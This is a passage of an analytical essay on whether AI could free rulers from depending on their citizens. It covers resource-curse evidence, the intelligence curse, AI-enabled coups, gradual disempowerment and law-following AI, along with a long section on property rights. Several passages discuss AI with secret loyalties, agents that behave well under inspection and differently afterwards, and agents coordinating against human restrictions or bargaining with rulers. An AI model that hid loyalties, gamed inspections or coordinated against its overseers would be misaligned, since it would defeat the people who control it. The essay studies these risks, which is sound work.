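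Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected oil to matter most when a ruler feels threatened. A ruler who depends on taxes loses revenue by banning meetings and closing newspapers, because people who cannot communicate or move about produce less. A ruler who depends on oil or foreign aid loses less. They used data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, and treated a government as under growing threat if riots, strikes, demonstrations, assassination attempts and revolutions had increased over five years. When threatened leaders needed very few supporters to stay in power, additional oil or aid income worth 10 per cent of the economy was followed by a decline in political freedoms and open government of about a fifth of a standard deviation. There was no clear effect where leaders needed many supporters.

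The result supports Ross's view that existing institutions matter, and it fits Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil. It gives less support to the idea that the threat of revolt is what matters, because the estimated effect of oil in the least democratic countries was slightly larger when unrest was falling. The measures are also crude. For example, general strikes count as a sign of both threat and freedom. However, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report similar results with a standard index of civil liberties.

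People can live comfortably under a ruler who does not need their taxes. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs. But citizens who depend on a ruler's generosity have little power to stop him if he changes his mind. In 2024, Kuwait's emir suspended the country's long-standing elected parliament. The foreigners who do most of the work in these countries have even less power, since the government can send them home.

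Even so, oil revenue has never completely freed a ruler from needing workers. In the autumn of 1978, some 37,000 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The Shah sent in troops, but they could not run the oilfields as well as the strikers had. He left the country in January 1979, and his government fell a few weeks later.

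## Whether rulers will still need their people

If machines could have run Iran's oilfields in 1978, the Shah would have needed neither the strikers nor the troops he sent in. So one practical test of whether AI has ended rulers' dependence on people is whether a government and the essential parts of its economy could keep running if most people refused to help.

No government could pass this test in December 2026. But rulers depend on people for production, taxes, administration, policing and war, and AI has advanced further in some of these than in others.

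### What AI would have to replace

To make workers unnecessary, AI would have to do physical work as well as office work. By late 2026 AI agents could do much of a programmer's job, but people still harvested crops, repaired power lines and built the data centres that AI runs on. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that office jobs will go before physical ones because robotics is less advanced, and that junior office jobs will go first. A strike by electricians would therefore hurt a government more than a strike by junior analysts, even if the analysts earn more.

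AI would make taxpayers unnecessary only if it generated income that a government could collect without them. In 2024 the US federal government raised about 84 per cent of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11 per cent from taxes on company profits. Drago and Laine suggest watching this mix for signs of such a change. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022. Oil, by comparison, provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The mix is easy to measure but could mislead, because a government that taxes profits instead of wages still needs employees just as much if the profits depend on their work.

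Administration is mostly reading, deciding and writing, so it may be the easiest of the five to automate. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American official who told the Washington Post in February 2025 that the "end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". Government offices still ran on human staff in late 2026. Rulers might share the official's goal because AI officials, if their makers could control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). Even crude automation can get round objections. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by simply averaging people's incomes, and demanded money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients with little human review. The government later conceded in court that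 debts calculated this way were unlawful.

To replace soldiers, AI would have to fight, move supplies and hold ground. By 2025, drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, but people piloted most of the drones, and both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Some Russian regions offered recruits signing bonuses worth more than a year's average pay, which a government would be unlikely to do if it could manage without soldiers.

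Police have to find people as well as arrest them. AI already does part of the finding, but officers still make the arrests.

Some of these needs could end well before others. If AI replaces soldiers and police before it replaces farm and factory workers, the ruler would still need people's work but could more easily force them to do it, as slaveholders did. If AI replaces workers first, soldiers keep their leverage while everyone else loses theirs, and may use it only for themselves.

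### Pay and jobs in the United States

If AI were already making workers unnecessary, pay and employment should show it. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below 50 per cent since records began in 1929. Yet *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) reports an unemployment rate of only 4.0 per cent in November.

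The labour share of around 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century comes from a different dataset than the pay figure and also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the ten-point gap between them doesn't mean workers have suddenly lost that much. On the narrower measure, the share peaked at about 58 per cent around 1970, and most of the fall since then came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

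The labour share can also fall without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If total income grows from 100 to 110 while pay grows from 52 to 54.6, the share drops from 52 to 49.6 per cent. The share also does not measure how much anyone needs workers. Water is a tiny part of a hospital's budget, but the hospital could not stay open without it. If every American employee stopped work, far more than 49.6 per cent of output would disappear.

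Low unemployment is better evidence that employers still wanted human workers in late 2026. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for a job, and it may be slow to show a change. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. Hiring had stalled by November, although a few weak months could have many causes other than AI.

Companies attribute few layoffs to AI, which is consistent with the unemployment rate. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI has increased demand for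 some kinds of labour.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on policing comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local police bought more of it after unrest in their area, so a simple comparison of places with and without the technology might make it look as though AI caused protests.

Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as rain and thunder affects whether people in a given place also protest. The researchers found that weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. For AI combined with high-resolution cameras, the researchers put the reduction at half,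 though the estimates in their table imply about 60 per cent. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference.

Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology replaced some of the people who watched the streets, but the police still needed staff to interpret its output.

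The main estimate is fairly uncertain, and in some versions of the analysis it is barely statistically significant. The counts of unrest also come from news reports, which censors can suppress. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which probably attract different amounts of censorship, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. The police later tracked down some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

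The technology is spreading. Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest. A later paper by the same economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they faced unrest at home. These purchases show that the governments expect the technology to help, but not how well it works for them.

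### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could take away the reasons that states and companies have for looking after ordinary people:

1. Powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can affect who holds power, through votes or threats.
2. AI will become able to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people can.
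3. States and companies will then get their money from AI, and a few of them will control it.
4. Rulers whose money doesn't come from their people tend to neglect them, as many oil states have done.
5. So powerful organisations will lose their reason to pay for schools, wages and welfare.

They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists describe in countries rich in oil or minerals. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI keeps improving, does not run out and could replace soldiers and officials too. They do not think it is inevitable, and they want people to spread control of AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions before it takes hold.

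A common objection is that some jobs are safe because customers want a human being. Most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that parents would still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. Companies without ordinary customers could sell land, energy and computing power to one another.

The weakest step is from 4 to 5, as Drago and Laine's own example of Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think such differences depend on the threats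 that rulers believe they face. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over.

If that is right, a rich ruler may still be generous while he has something to fear. Norway's voters had a similar effect by peaceful means, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. AI income alone would therefore not be enough to produce the resource curse unless AI also protected rulers from revolts and elections.

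Goldstein and Salib object to the comparison with oil states for a different reason. The original theory applied to governments that live on money from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A government that taxes AI companies at home would still depend on the companies' owners to pay. This is true, but the government could then depend on a handful of owners instead of millions of workers.

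### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who seizes power has always needed help from many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could do those people's work in the armed forces, the police and the civil service. Those who develop or control the AI could also make it loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, and a small group might have sole access to the most capable systems. Together, these conditions would let a few people take over a country that did not support them.

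Unlike the intelligence curse, a plot to seize a country requires somebody to want power and act to get it. AI would only have to replace the people whose refusal could stop the plot, so most people could still have jobs. AI could replace those people years before it replaced workers such as plumbers. The remaining workers would still have some influence, because strikes could make the country less valuable to whoever had seized it.

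South Korea shows how much refusal can matter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members got inside anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and he lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it noted that the soldiers and police had been passive in carrying out their orders. Machines built to obey him would have carried out the same orders without delay.

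The danger does not depend entirely on AI being less scrupulous than people. Suppose that an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, any one of whom could block it, and that each would obey with a probability of 95 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

*0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%*

If 100 copies of one AI model replace the human officials, and all the copies make the same decision, the chance is 95 per cent. The true difference would be smaller, because human officials watch one another and share the same fears, so their decisions are not independent. But a government staffed by copies of one model would lose much of the protection that comes from people disagreeing.

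Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to forbid AI that serves one person's bid for power, test systems for hidden loyalties, and make sure no small group has sole access to the most capable ones. These measures would do less to prevent the intelligence curse, which could happen under a lawful government with no secret plans.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if nobody intends it. A coffee drinker can buy coffee although none of the farmers, shippers and baristas cares about her, because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. The argument generalises from cases like this:

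1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human work and thought to function.
2. Competition rewards companies and states that replace people with better or cheaper AI, and those that hold back fall behind.
3. As AI replaces people, both their deliberate choices and their usefulness have less effect on what these systems do.
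4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. For example, companies can use their profits to influence the laws that might have restrained them.
6. People eventually lose the power to direct resources or affect events, and may be unable to get it back.

In the intelligence curse, rulers and owners neglect other people but remain in charge. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, rulers and owners may lose control too. A minister might first ask an AI system to draft a law, then ask it which law to pass, and later need it to explain what the existing laws mean, all while keeping his title. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because each owner would still be under pressure to hand over more decisions than his rivals do.

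The account is strongest on competition and weakest on how people would respond to it. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters who lost their jobs to AI would demand redistribution to avoid starving. With that money they would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to make what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but doubt that a state funded by taxes on AI would have much reason to keep listening to its citizens. The disagreement is about whether voting would still influence the state once it no longer needed voters for anything else. No democracy has been in that position, so past elections cannot settle the question.

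Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, though people have usually resisted technologies that threatened them. People's expectations also change what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI might likewise cause a political upheaval long before AI could take control. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

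This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. It makes the path harder to predict but does not show that resistance would succeed. People who rebel while their government still needs workers and soldiers can refuse to work or fight. If they wait until the harm is obvious, refusing may give them much less leverage, and gradual change makes waiting more likely.

### Armed citizens and disloyal machines

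All three arguments would be weaker if rulers still feared revolution, as the nineteenth-century elites who extended the vote did. Goldstein and Salib suggest that this fear might survive because new technology may arm citizens as well as governments, and because AI agents may have aims of their own and bargain with the rulers they work for.

The first reason draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which says that technology may eventually make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people. Myanmar offers a small test. After the army seized power in 2021, rebels using 3D-printed guns and commercial drones took a great deal of territory. These cheap weapons helped the rebels only until the army, which was richer, acquired more drones and jamming equipment. In 2025 the army retook several towns.

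The ability to cause a disaster is also a poor substitute for the ability to strike. Strikers can promise to go back to work if the government meets their demands, and the government can see whether they do. Nobody can promise that every citizen with a terrible weapon will refrain from using it. Suppose that ten million people could each cause a disaster, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. There would be ten disasters a year on average. If generous treatment cut everyone's chance by nine-tenths, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in any year. A frightened ruler might therefore spend money on watching people rather than on satisfying them. Bostrom thought that a vulnerable world might need extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance.

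The second reason is more plausible than it would have seemed a few years ago. In 2026, OpenAI agents set up their own message board, which showed that AI systems can coordinate against restrictions people place on them. Agents that ran an army or a tax office could demand something in return for their work.

But the AI agents would be bargaining for themselves. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with little wealth might want taxes and transfers, as poor voters do. Unless those transfers also went to people, the agents would become the group whose support the ruler had to buy. The British reformers of 1832 gave the vote to some property owners but not to farm labourers, and a ruler could likewise include AI agents and leave out humans. Humans and AI agents might become allies if both wanted legal limits on the ruler, but the agents would do nearly all the work, and humans would have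 to hope that they stayed friendly.

A ruler whose AI agents might bargain rather than obey has a reason to keep human soldiers and officials. This protects people, but only until developers learn to make AI reliably loyal, which most of them are trying to do for good reasons.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building "law-following AIs", which would serve their users loyally but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble. Unlike human officials, henchmen can't be deterred by the risk of going to prison themselves, so a government staffed by them would lose one of the main restraints on official crime.

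They give the example of a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it isn't legally a person. He cannot sue the medical staff, because the AI deceived them, and in some states he cannot sue the state either. A legislature could fix this by making the state liable, but damages would not restore his sight. An AI warden that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

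O'Keefe and colleagues are doubtful about the simpler response of keeping AI agents out of government, because citizens would miss out on better services, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might use AI agents anyway. They would instead bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless the agents can be shown to follow the law.

The proposal has one advantage over human refusal, which is that copies of a law-following model would all refuse together without having to coordinate. The Russian troops of 1917 brought down the tsar only when enough of them refused at once.

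But the proposal can protect people no better than the law does, and rulers often make the law. Agents that followed German law in 1935 would have enforced the Nuremberg Laws against Jews. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, they would have sent escaped people back to slavery, which many northerners refused to do. The Russian troops broke the law when they mutinied. People sometimes refuse lawful orders because they are cruel, and an agent built only to follow the law would not. The proposal works best in a country with a sound constitution, where a would-be dictator would first have to change the law in public and might lose the vote.

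Whoever controls the model may also be able to retrain it. A general who wants to turn an army against its government has to win over or replace many people, and some of them will reveal the plan. Someone with access to an AI model's internal settings could change every copy at once. A government could require several independent bodies, such as a court and a parliamentary committee, to approve each change, but it would have to give them control over the computers, not just a right to be consulted.

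They would also need to know whether the safeguard worked. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them state power. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build in lasting legal compliance. An agent might behave well during inspection and differently afterwards. Even an honest agent could be fooled by a forged court ruling or a false report of an attack. It may know only what its operators show it, whereas a soldier outside a parliament can at least see who is inside. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who support the idea, call law-following AI only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

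The safeguard matters most in armies and intelligence services, which are also the least willing to let outsiders inspect their systems. Parliaments and courts would find it easier to insist on inspection while those services still employ people who can refuse to install an AI agent that has failed its tests.

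## Property rights as a limit on power, and as a source of it

People might still be safe from a ruler who no longer needed their work if they owned things he could not take. A property right is a claim to hold, use and transfer something, and other people, including officials, generally respect or enforce that claim. Property rights have protected many people from their rulers, but they have also given some people power over others, most completely when one person owned another.

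### How ownership protects people

Property rights give rulers a reason not to seize what others own. A king who wants a merchant's warehouse can send soldiers, but if everyone recognises it as the merchant's, other merchants will see the seizure as a threat to themselves. They may hide their goods, move abroad or refuse to lend to the king.

Property can also give people a living that no ruler controls. Claassen's *Property and Political Power* quotes Jeremy Waldron's argument that if every resource were under public control, people would have to answer to others for everything they did, since even standing somewhere uses land. The Soviet Union came close to this. The state was nearly the only employer, and not having a job was a crime. In 1964 a Leningrad court convicted the poet Joseph Brodsky of "social parasitism" and sentenced him to five years of exile and labour.

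But people who own little may depend on someone who owns a lot. In 1962 Fannie Lou Hamer, who worked on a Mississippi cotton plantation, tried to register to vote, and the owner threw her off the land.

The third kind of protection comes from separating ownership from government. Claassen, drawing on Rafe Blaufarb's history *The Great Demarcation*, explains that the two were mixed in France before 1789. A lord's estate came with powers over the people who lived on it. They owed him dues and menial work, and he could try them in his own court. Public offices were also private property. From the sixteenth century the monarchy raised money by selling posts in the courts, the army and the bureaucracy, and the buyers could resell them, include them in a dowry or borrow against them.

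On the night of 4 August 1789, with peasants rioting across the country, France's National Assembly voted to end a system in which owning land could give someone the right to govern and people could own public offices. Its decree abolished serfdom, manorial courts and noble privileges. A landowner has much less power over his neighbours, however rich he is, if he cannot judge them in his own court.

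The separation was hard to carry out. The Assembly at first treated most of the lords' dues as contracts, so peasants had to buy them out at a price almost none could afford. The legislature later presumed instead that the dues were the product of domination, which the lords' defenders called expropriation. The revolutionaries overrode some people's claims to create a more secure kind of property. They also gathered all public power in one place, and within a few years Napoleon had taken it over.

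### Why a ruler would leave property alone

A ruler with an army can usually overpower any single owner. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a thief has reason to restrain himself once he settles down. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit takes only part, so that people keep producing, and he drives other thieves away. Suppose output is 100 if he takes nothing and falls by 1 for every percentage point he takes. He gets the most by taking 50 per cent, which gives him 25 out of an output of 50. This restraint protects people little, because he would take more if he could do so without reducing output. It also lasts only as long as he expects to rule, since a king who thinks he will lose his throne next month has no reason to care about next year's harvest.

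Property owners are safer if they would unite to bring down a ruler who robbed any of them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and can rob either, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist. If both resist, the robbery fails and the ruler falls, but if only one does, the robbery succeeds.

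To see how the game works, suppose that each group has 8, a robbery takes 3, and resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it succeeds. If the ruler robs only A, the groups end up with:

| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 8 |
| **A submits** | A has 5, B has 7 | A has 5, B has 8 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A knows this and submits. Robbing both groups would be riskier for the ruler than robbing only one, because each group would then have 7 if both resisted and only 5 if both submitted.

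The calculation changes if the game goes on for years, because a group that abandons its neighbour may later have to face the ruler alone. Suppose that B values next year's income at 0.95 times this year's, and expects the ruler to rob it every year from next year on if it abandons A. Helping A costs B 1 today, while the robberies would cost it the equivalent of 57. B should help even if abandoning A would raise its chance of being robbed each year by only 2 percentage points.

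But if B is sure that the ruler will only ever rob A, B has nothing to gain by helping, and the ruler can keep robbing A indefinitely. Both outcomes are stable, and which one happens depends on what the groups expect of each other.

With these numbers, A should resist only if it thinks the chance that B will join in is more than one in three. That expectation depends on whether A and B agree about what counts as a violation. If soldiers carry off A's grain, B will probably see it as robbery. But a special tax in wartime might look like robbery to A and ordinary government to B, and A may then submit even if B would have helped. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish wrongdoers together only if they share a way of deciding what deserves punishment. A constitution cannot enforce itself, but it can provide this shared standard, which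 lets people predict which acts others will refuse to tolerate.

Weingast applies the game to England's revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, Charles II weakened the Whigs by taking control of town charters, and the Tories mostly let him. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. Their 1689 Declaration of Rights listed things no king could do, such as raise money without Parliament's consent.

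A ruler may gain from limits on his power. He needs supporters to defeat his rivals, and they want to know that he will still reward them after he wins. Myerson (2019) argues that leaders under constitutional constraints can have an advantage over absolute rulers, whose promises are harder to believe. But this advantage gives a ruler a reason to protect only the people whose support he needs.

### England after 1688

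Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the Glorious Revolution made property in England more secure by limiting the Crown. The Stuart kings had forced people to lend to them and often repaid late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying bankers to whom he owed more than £1 million. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxes and closely monitored spending, so lenders had more reason to expect repayment. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

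Gregory Clark tested the argument in 1996 by looking at private property instead of loans to the government. If a field brings in £5 a year and buyers want a return of 5 per cent, it will sell for £100. If they also think there is a 2 per cent chance each year of losing it, they will pay only about £70. A revolution that removed this danger should have raised the price of land and lowered the return on it. Clark found no such change around 1688, and concluded that private property had been secure in England since at least 1600.

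Both findings can be right. The Crown had been dangerous to its creditors, but landowners probably had less to fear from it, since they ran local justice and filled much of Parliament. Clark's evidence still counts heavily against the larger claim that England grew rich because the revolution of 1688 made everyone's property safe.

The limits on the king also made the state stronger. Tax revenue more than doubled within a generation. That revenue and the cheap loans paid for a navy that helped Britain conquer territory abroad. Property rights at home therefore helped Britain dominate people elsewhere.

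### Protection for insiders

A dictator can protect some people's property without protecting everyone's. Porfirio Díaz ruled Mexico for most of the period from 1876 to 1911, and neither courts nor elections could restrain him. Investors nevertheless put large sums into railways, banks and factories. Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer attributed this in 2003 to his selective protection of property. Díaz gave favoured businessmen privileges that made them rich, and they shared the profits with politicians whose support he needed. The largest bank, Banamex, lent money to the government and received tax exemptions and protection from competitors. Powerful politicians sat on bank boards and collected fees, so they would have lost money if Díaz had robbed the shareholders.

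Villagers had no such partners. Many lost their land to large estates, and by 1910 most rural families owned none.

In terms of Weingast's game, Díaz was paying the investors (group B) out of what he took from the villagers (group A). If a ruler takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B, B has 9 and would be worse off if the ruler lost power. The investors' property was therefore secure partly because Díaz was taking property from the villagers.

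### Comparing countries

Countries with secure property rights tend to be richer. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) compares income per person with the World Bank's Rule of Law index, on which most countries score between −2 and 2. A country that scores one point higher is on average about two and a half times as rich. This does not show that the rule of law makes countries rich, since rich countries can afford better courts.

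To separate the two, Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson studied former European colonies. Where disease killed many Europeans, few settled, and the colonisers tended to set up institutions to extract wealth from the local population. Where many settled, poorer Europeans could resist such plans, partly because they could move to the frontier. The researchers argue that these early institutions shaped later ones, and that the old death rates affect incomes today only through institutions. On that assumption, an extra point on the index makes a country about four and a half times as rich.

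The assumption is hard to prove, and the data are poor. David Albouy objected in 2012 that the original study assigned 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries. The index also covers much more than property, including crime, the police, civil liberties and the independence of judges. The evidence therefore supports the importance of a broad group of institutions, but does not isolate the contribution of property rights.

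The comparison also measures wealth, not domination. Acemoglu gives the example of colonial Barbados, where English planters held their plantations and slaves securely. He says Barbados lacked secure property rights because he uses the term only for rights that protect a broad cross-section of society. If secure property rights must protect most people by definition, it is unsurprising that they go with less domination. A harder question is whether domination becomes less likely when the law protects whatever people happen to own.

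### Property in people

American slaveholders relied on the law that was supposed to protect citizens from their government. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories, partly because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation, all of it for slaveholders. The sum was about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending.

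In *Slavery and other property rights* (2006), the economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf tries to explain why people became property in some societies and not in others. Ethnographic records show that slavery was rare among hunter-gatherers. It was most common among farmers who had metal tools but no ploughs, and less common among those with ploughs. Lagerlöf models a society whose elite chooses whichever of three arrangements benefits it most: sharing the land equally with everyone else, owning both the land and the people, or owning the land and hiring free workers.

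Let *A* be the amount of land, adjusted for its productivity, and *P* the number of other people for each member of the landowning elite. Each person needs food *c* to be able to work, and each slave requires γ guards, who also have to eat. The landowners' share of output when workers are free is α. If there is enough land to employ everyone, a member of the elite receives:

- with shared land, *(A/P)^α*
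- with slavery, *A^α (P/(1 + γ))^(1−α) − cP*
- with free labour, *α A^α P^(1−α)*

Suppose that *A* is 900, α is 0.5, *c* is 1 and γ is 0.2, which means one guard for every five slaves. The payoffs are then:

| Other people per member of the elite | Shared land | Slavery | Free labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.0 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 173.9 | 150.0 |
| 180 | 2.2 | 187.4 | 201.2 |

When people are very scarce, the elite cannot spare any of them as guards and does best by sharing the land. With 100 people, for example, a free worker would earn 1.5, while feeding a slave and his share of a guard takes only 1.2, so the elite gains more from slavery. With 180 people, competition for work lowers the wage to 1.12, and hiring workers costs less than keeping slaves.

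If the amount of land then doubles, slavery yields 339.6 and free labour 284.6. Lagerlöf thinks something like this happened in the Americas. Serfdom had mostly ended in western Europe, but Europeans who acquired much land overseas, with few workers to farm it, turned to slavery.

The model does less well at explaining how slavery ended. Like Domar's theory of serfdom, it wrongly implies that the Black Death revived forced labour in western Europe. It would also imply that rising productivity brought slavery back after the industrial revolution, but Lagerlöf avoids this by assuming that complicated industrial work makes slaves more expensive to supervise. In the model, slavery ends only when it stops being profitable for the elite, but most economic historians think it was still profitable in the American South in 1860. A war ended it there, and moral campaigners played a large part in ending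 it in Britain.

Property rights alone do not limit domination. They protected only people whom the law allowed to own property, and slaveholders usually had more influence over that law than slaves did.

### Oligarchs who disarm

Modern democracies no longer let anyone own people, but they still protect very large fortunes. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters, whose book *Oligarchy* Claassen discusses, thinks this protection has helped the rich stay powerful. Large fortunes cause conflict, so their owners need force to defend them. Warlords ruled directly, and other rich men hired armed guards. In a democracy, oligarchs give up their weapons and let others govern, and the state protects their property, largely with middle-class taxpayers' money. They can then spend their own money on lawyers, consultants and lobbyists who protect their income from taxes. Winters believes oligarchy and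 democracy can coexist indefinitely, as long as the majority does not vote to take the fortunes of the rich.

He interprets the United States Constitution this way. In the 1780s, indebted farmers and their creditors fought over taxes and debts, sometimes violently. The Constitution gave the federal government control over printing money and bankruptcy law, so state legislatures could no longer use either to help debtors.

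Winters shows that the rich can keep their wealth under democracy, but it is less clear that they dominate everyone else. A medieval baron could send armed men to take his neighbour's house, while a billionaire has to persuade the neighbour to sell. People who are not rich benefit greatly from the rich being disarmed.

How much of this gain remains depends on how easily money can buy laws. Claassen thinks money can buy a good deal of influence. He calls wealth beyond what a person needs for an ordinary standard of living "discretionary property", because its owner can invest it in campaigns, lobbying or the media. Guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum would not remove this advantage, so he proposes a maximum ratio between the largest and smallest fortunes. He admits he cannot say exactly what the ratio should be.

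Disarmed oligarchs are also vulnerable to the state that protects them. As Ertürk (2019) describes in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, they must deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline members of their own group. Russia's tycoons failed to deter it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, had been funding opposition parties when police arrested him in October 2003. The government then used tax claims to break up his oil company, Yukos. The other tycoons mostly did not intervene, like group B in Weingast's game.

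### When people keep only what they can win

Without property rights, what people have would depend on winning conflicts. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models how power would then spread or concentrate over time. The players are *N* families or groups. Each generation inherits some power, such as weapons or political connections, which decays unless the family pays to maintain it. The players then compete for a prize of fixed size, and player *i*, with power *xᵢ*, wins with probability

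*e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + … + e^(λx_N))*

The number λ measures how strongly power affects the result. Papazyan assumes that the cost of adding power rises more and more steeply with speed, and that already having power never makes it more expensive to gain more. Papazyan also assumes that each generation cares only about its own gains and that power has an upper limit.

Over time, such a society settles into equality, rule by a few or rule by one, depending on where it starts. Rivals of similar strength drive each other to keep up, while those who fall far behind give up. Papazyan's main result is that equality among powerful players becomes unstable once their number passes a threshold. If the upper limit on power is very high and maintaining power always takes resources, only dictatorships and sufficiently small oligarchies remain stable in large societies, unless conflict yields too little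 to sustain even a dictator.

The reason is that each player gains less from keeping up as the number of rivals grows. When all *N* players have the maximum power, a little more power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate

*λ(N − 1)/N²*

Equality is stable only if the benefit is higher than the marginal cost of maintaining power. If λ is 4 and the cost is 0.3, the benefit is 1 with two players, 0.306 with 12 and 0.284 with 13, so equality can last among 12 players but not among 13.

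Papazyan concludes that power must become concentrated in large societies unless something outside the contest intervenes, and that today's growing inequality will not correct itself. But by the paper's conditions, a society where nobody has any power can also be stable. This requires the same benefit to be no greater than the marginal cost of acquiring a first unit of power. That condition is more likely to hold as the number of players grows. If the cost is 0.25, for example, such a society is stable with 15 or more players, though it could still collapse if one player got far enough ahead.

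Several of the model's assumptions may also make concentration more likely than it is in reality. The players cannot form coalitions, although the band of 30 relied on coalitions to restrain its strongest member. They can fight over what exists but cannot invest in producing more. Equality among the powerful could survive in large societies if the prize grew fast enough with the number of players, and it would also survive if the players cared enough about the distant future.

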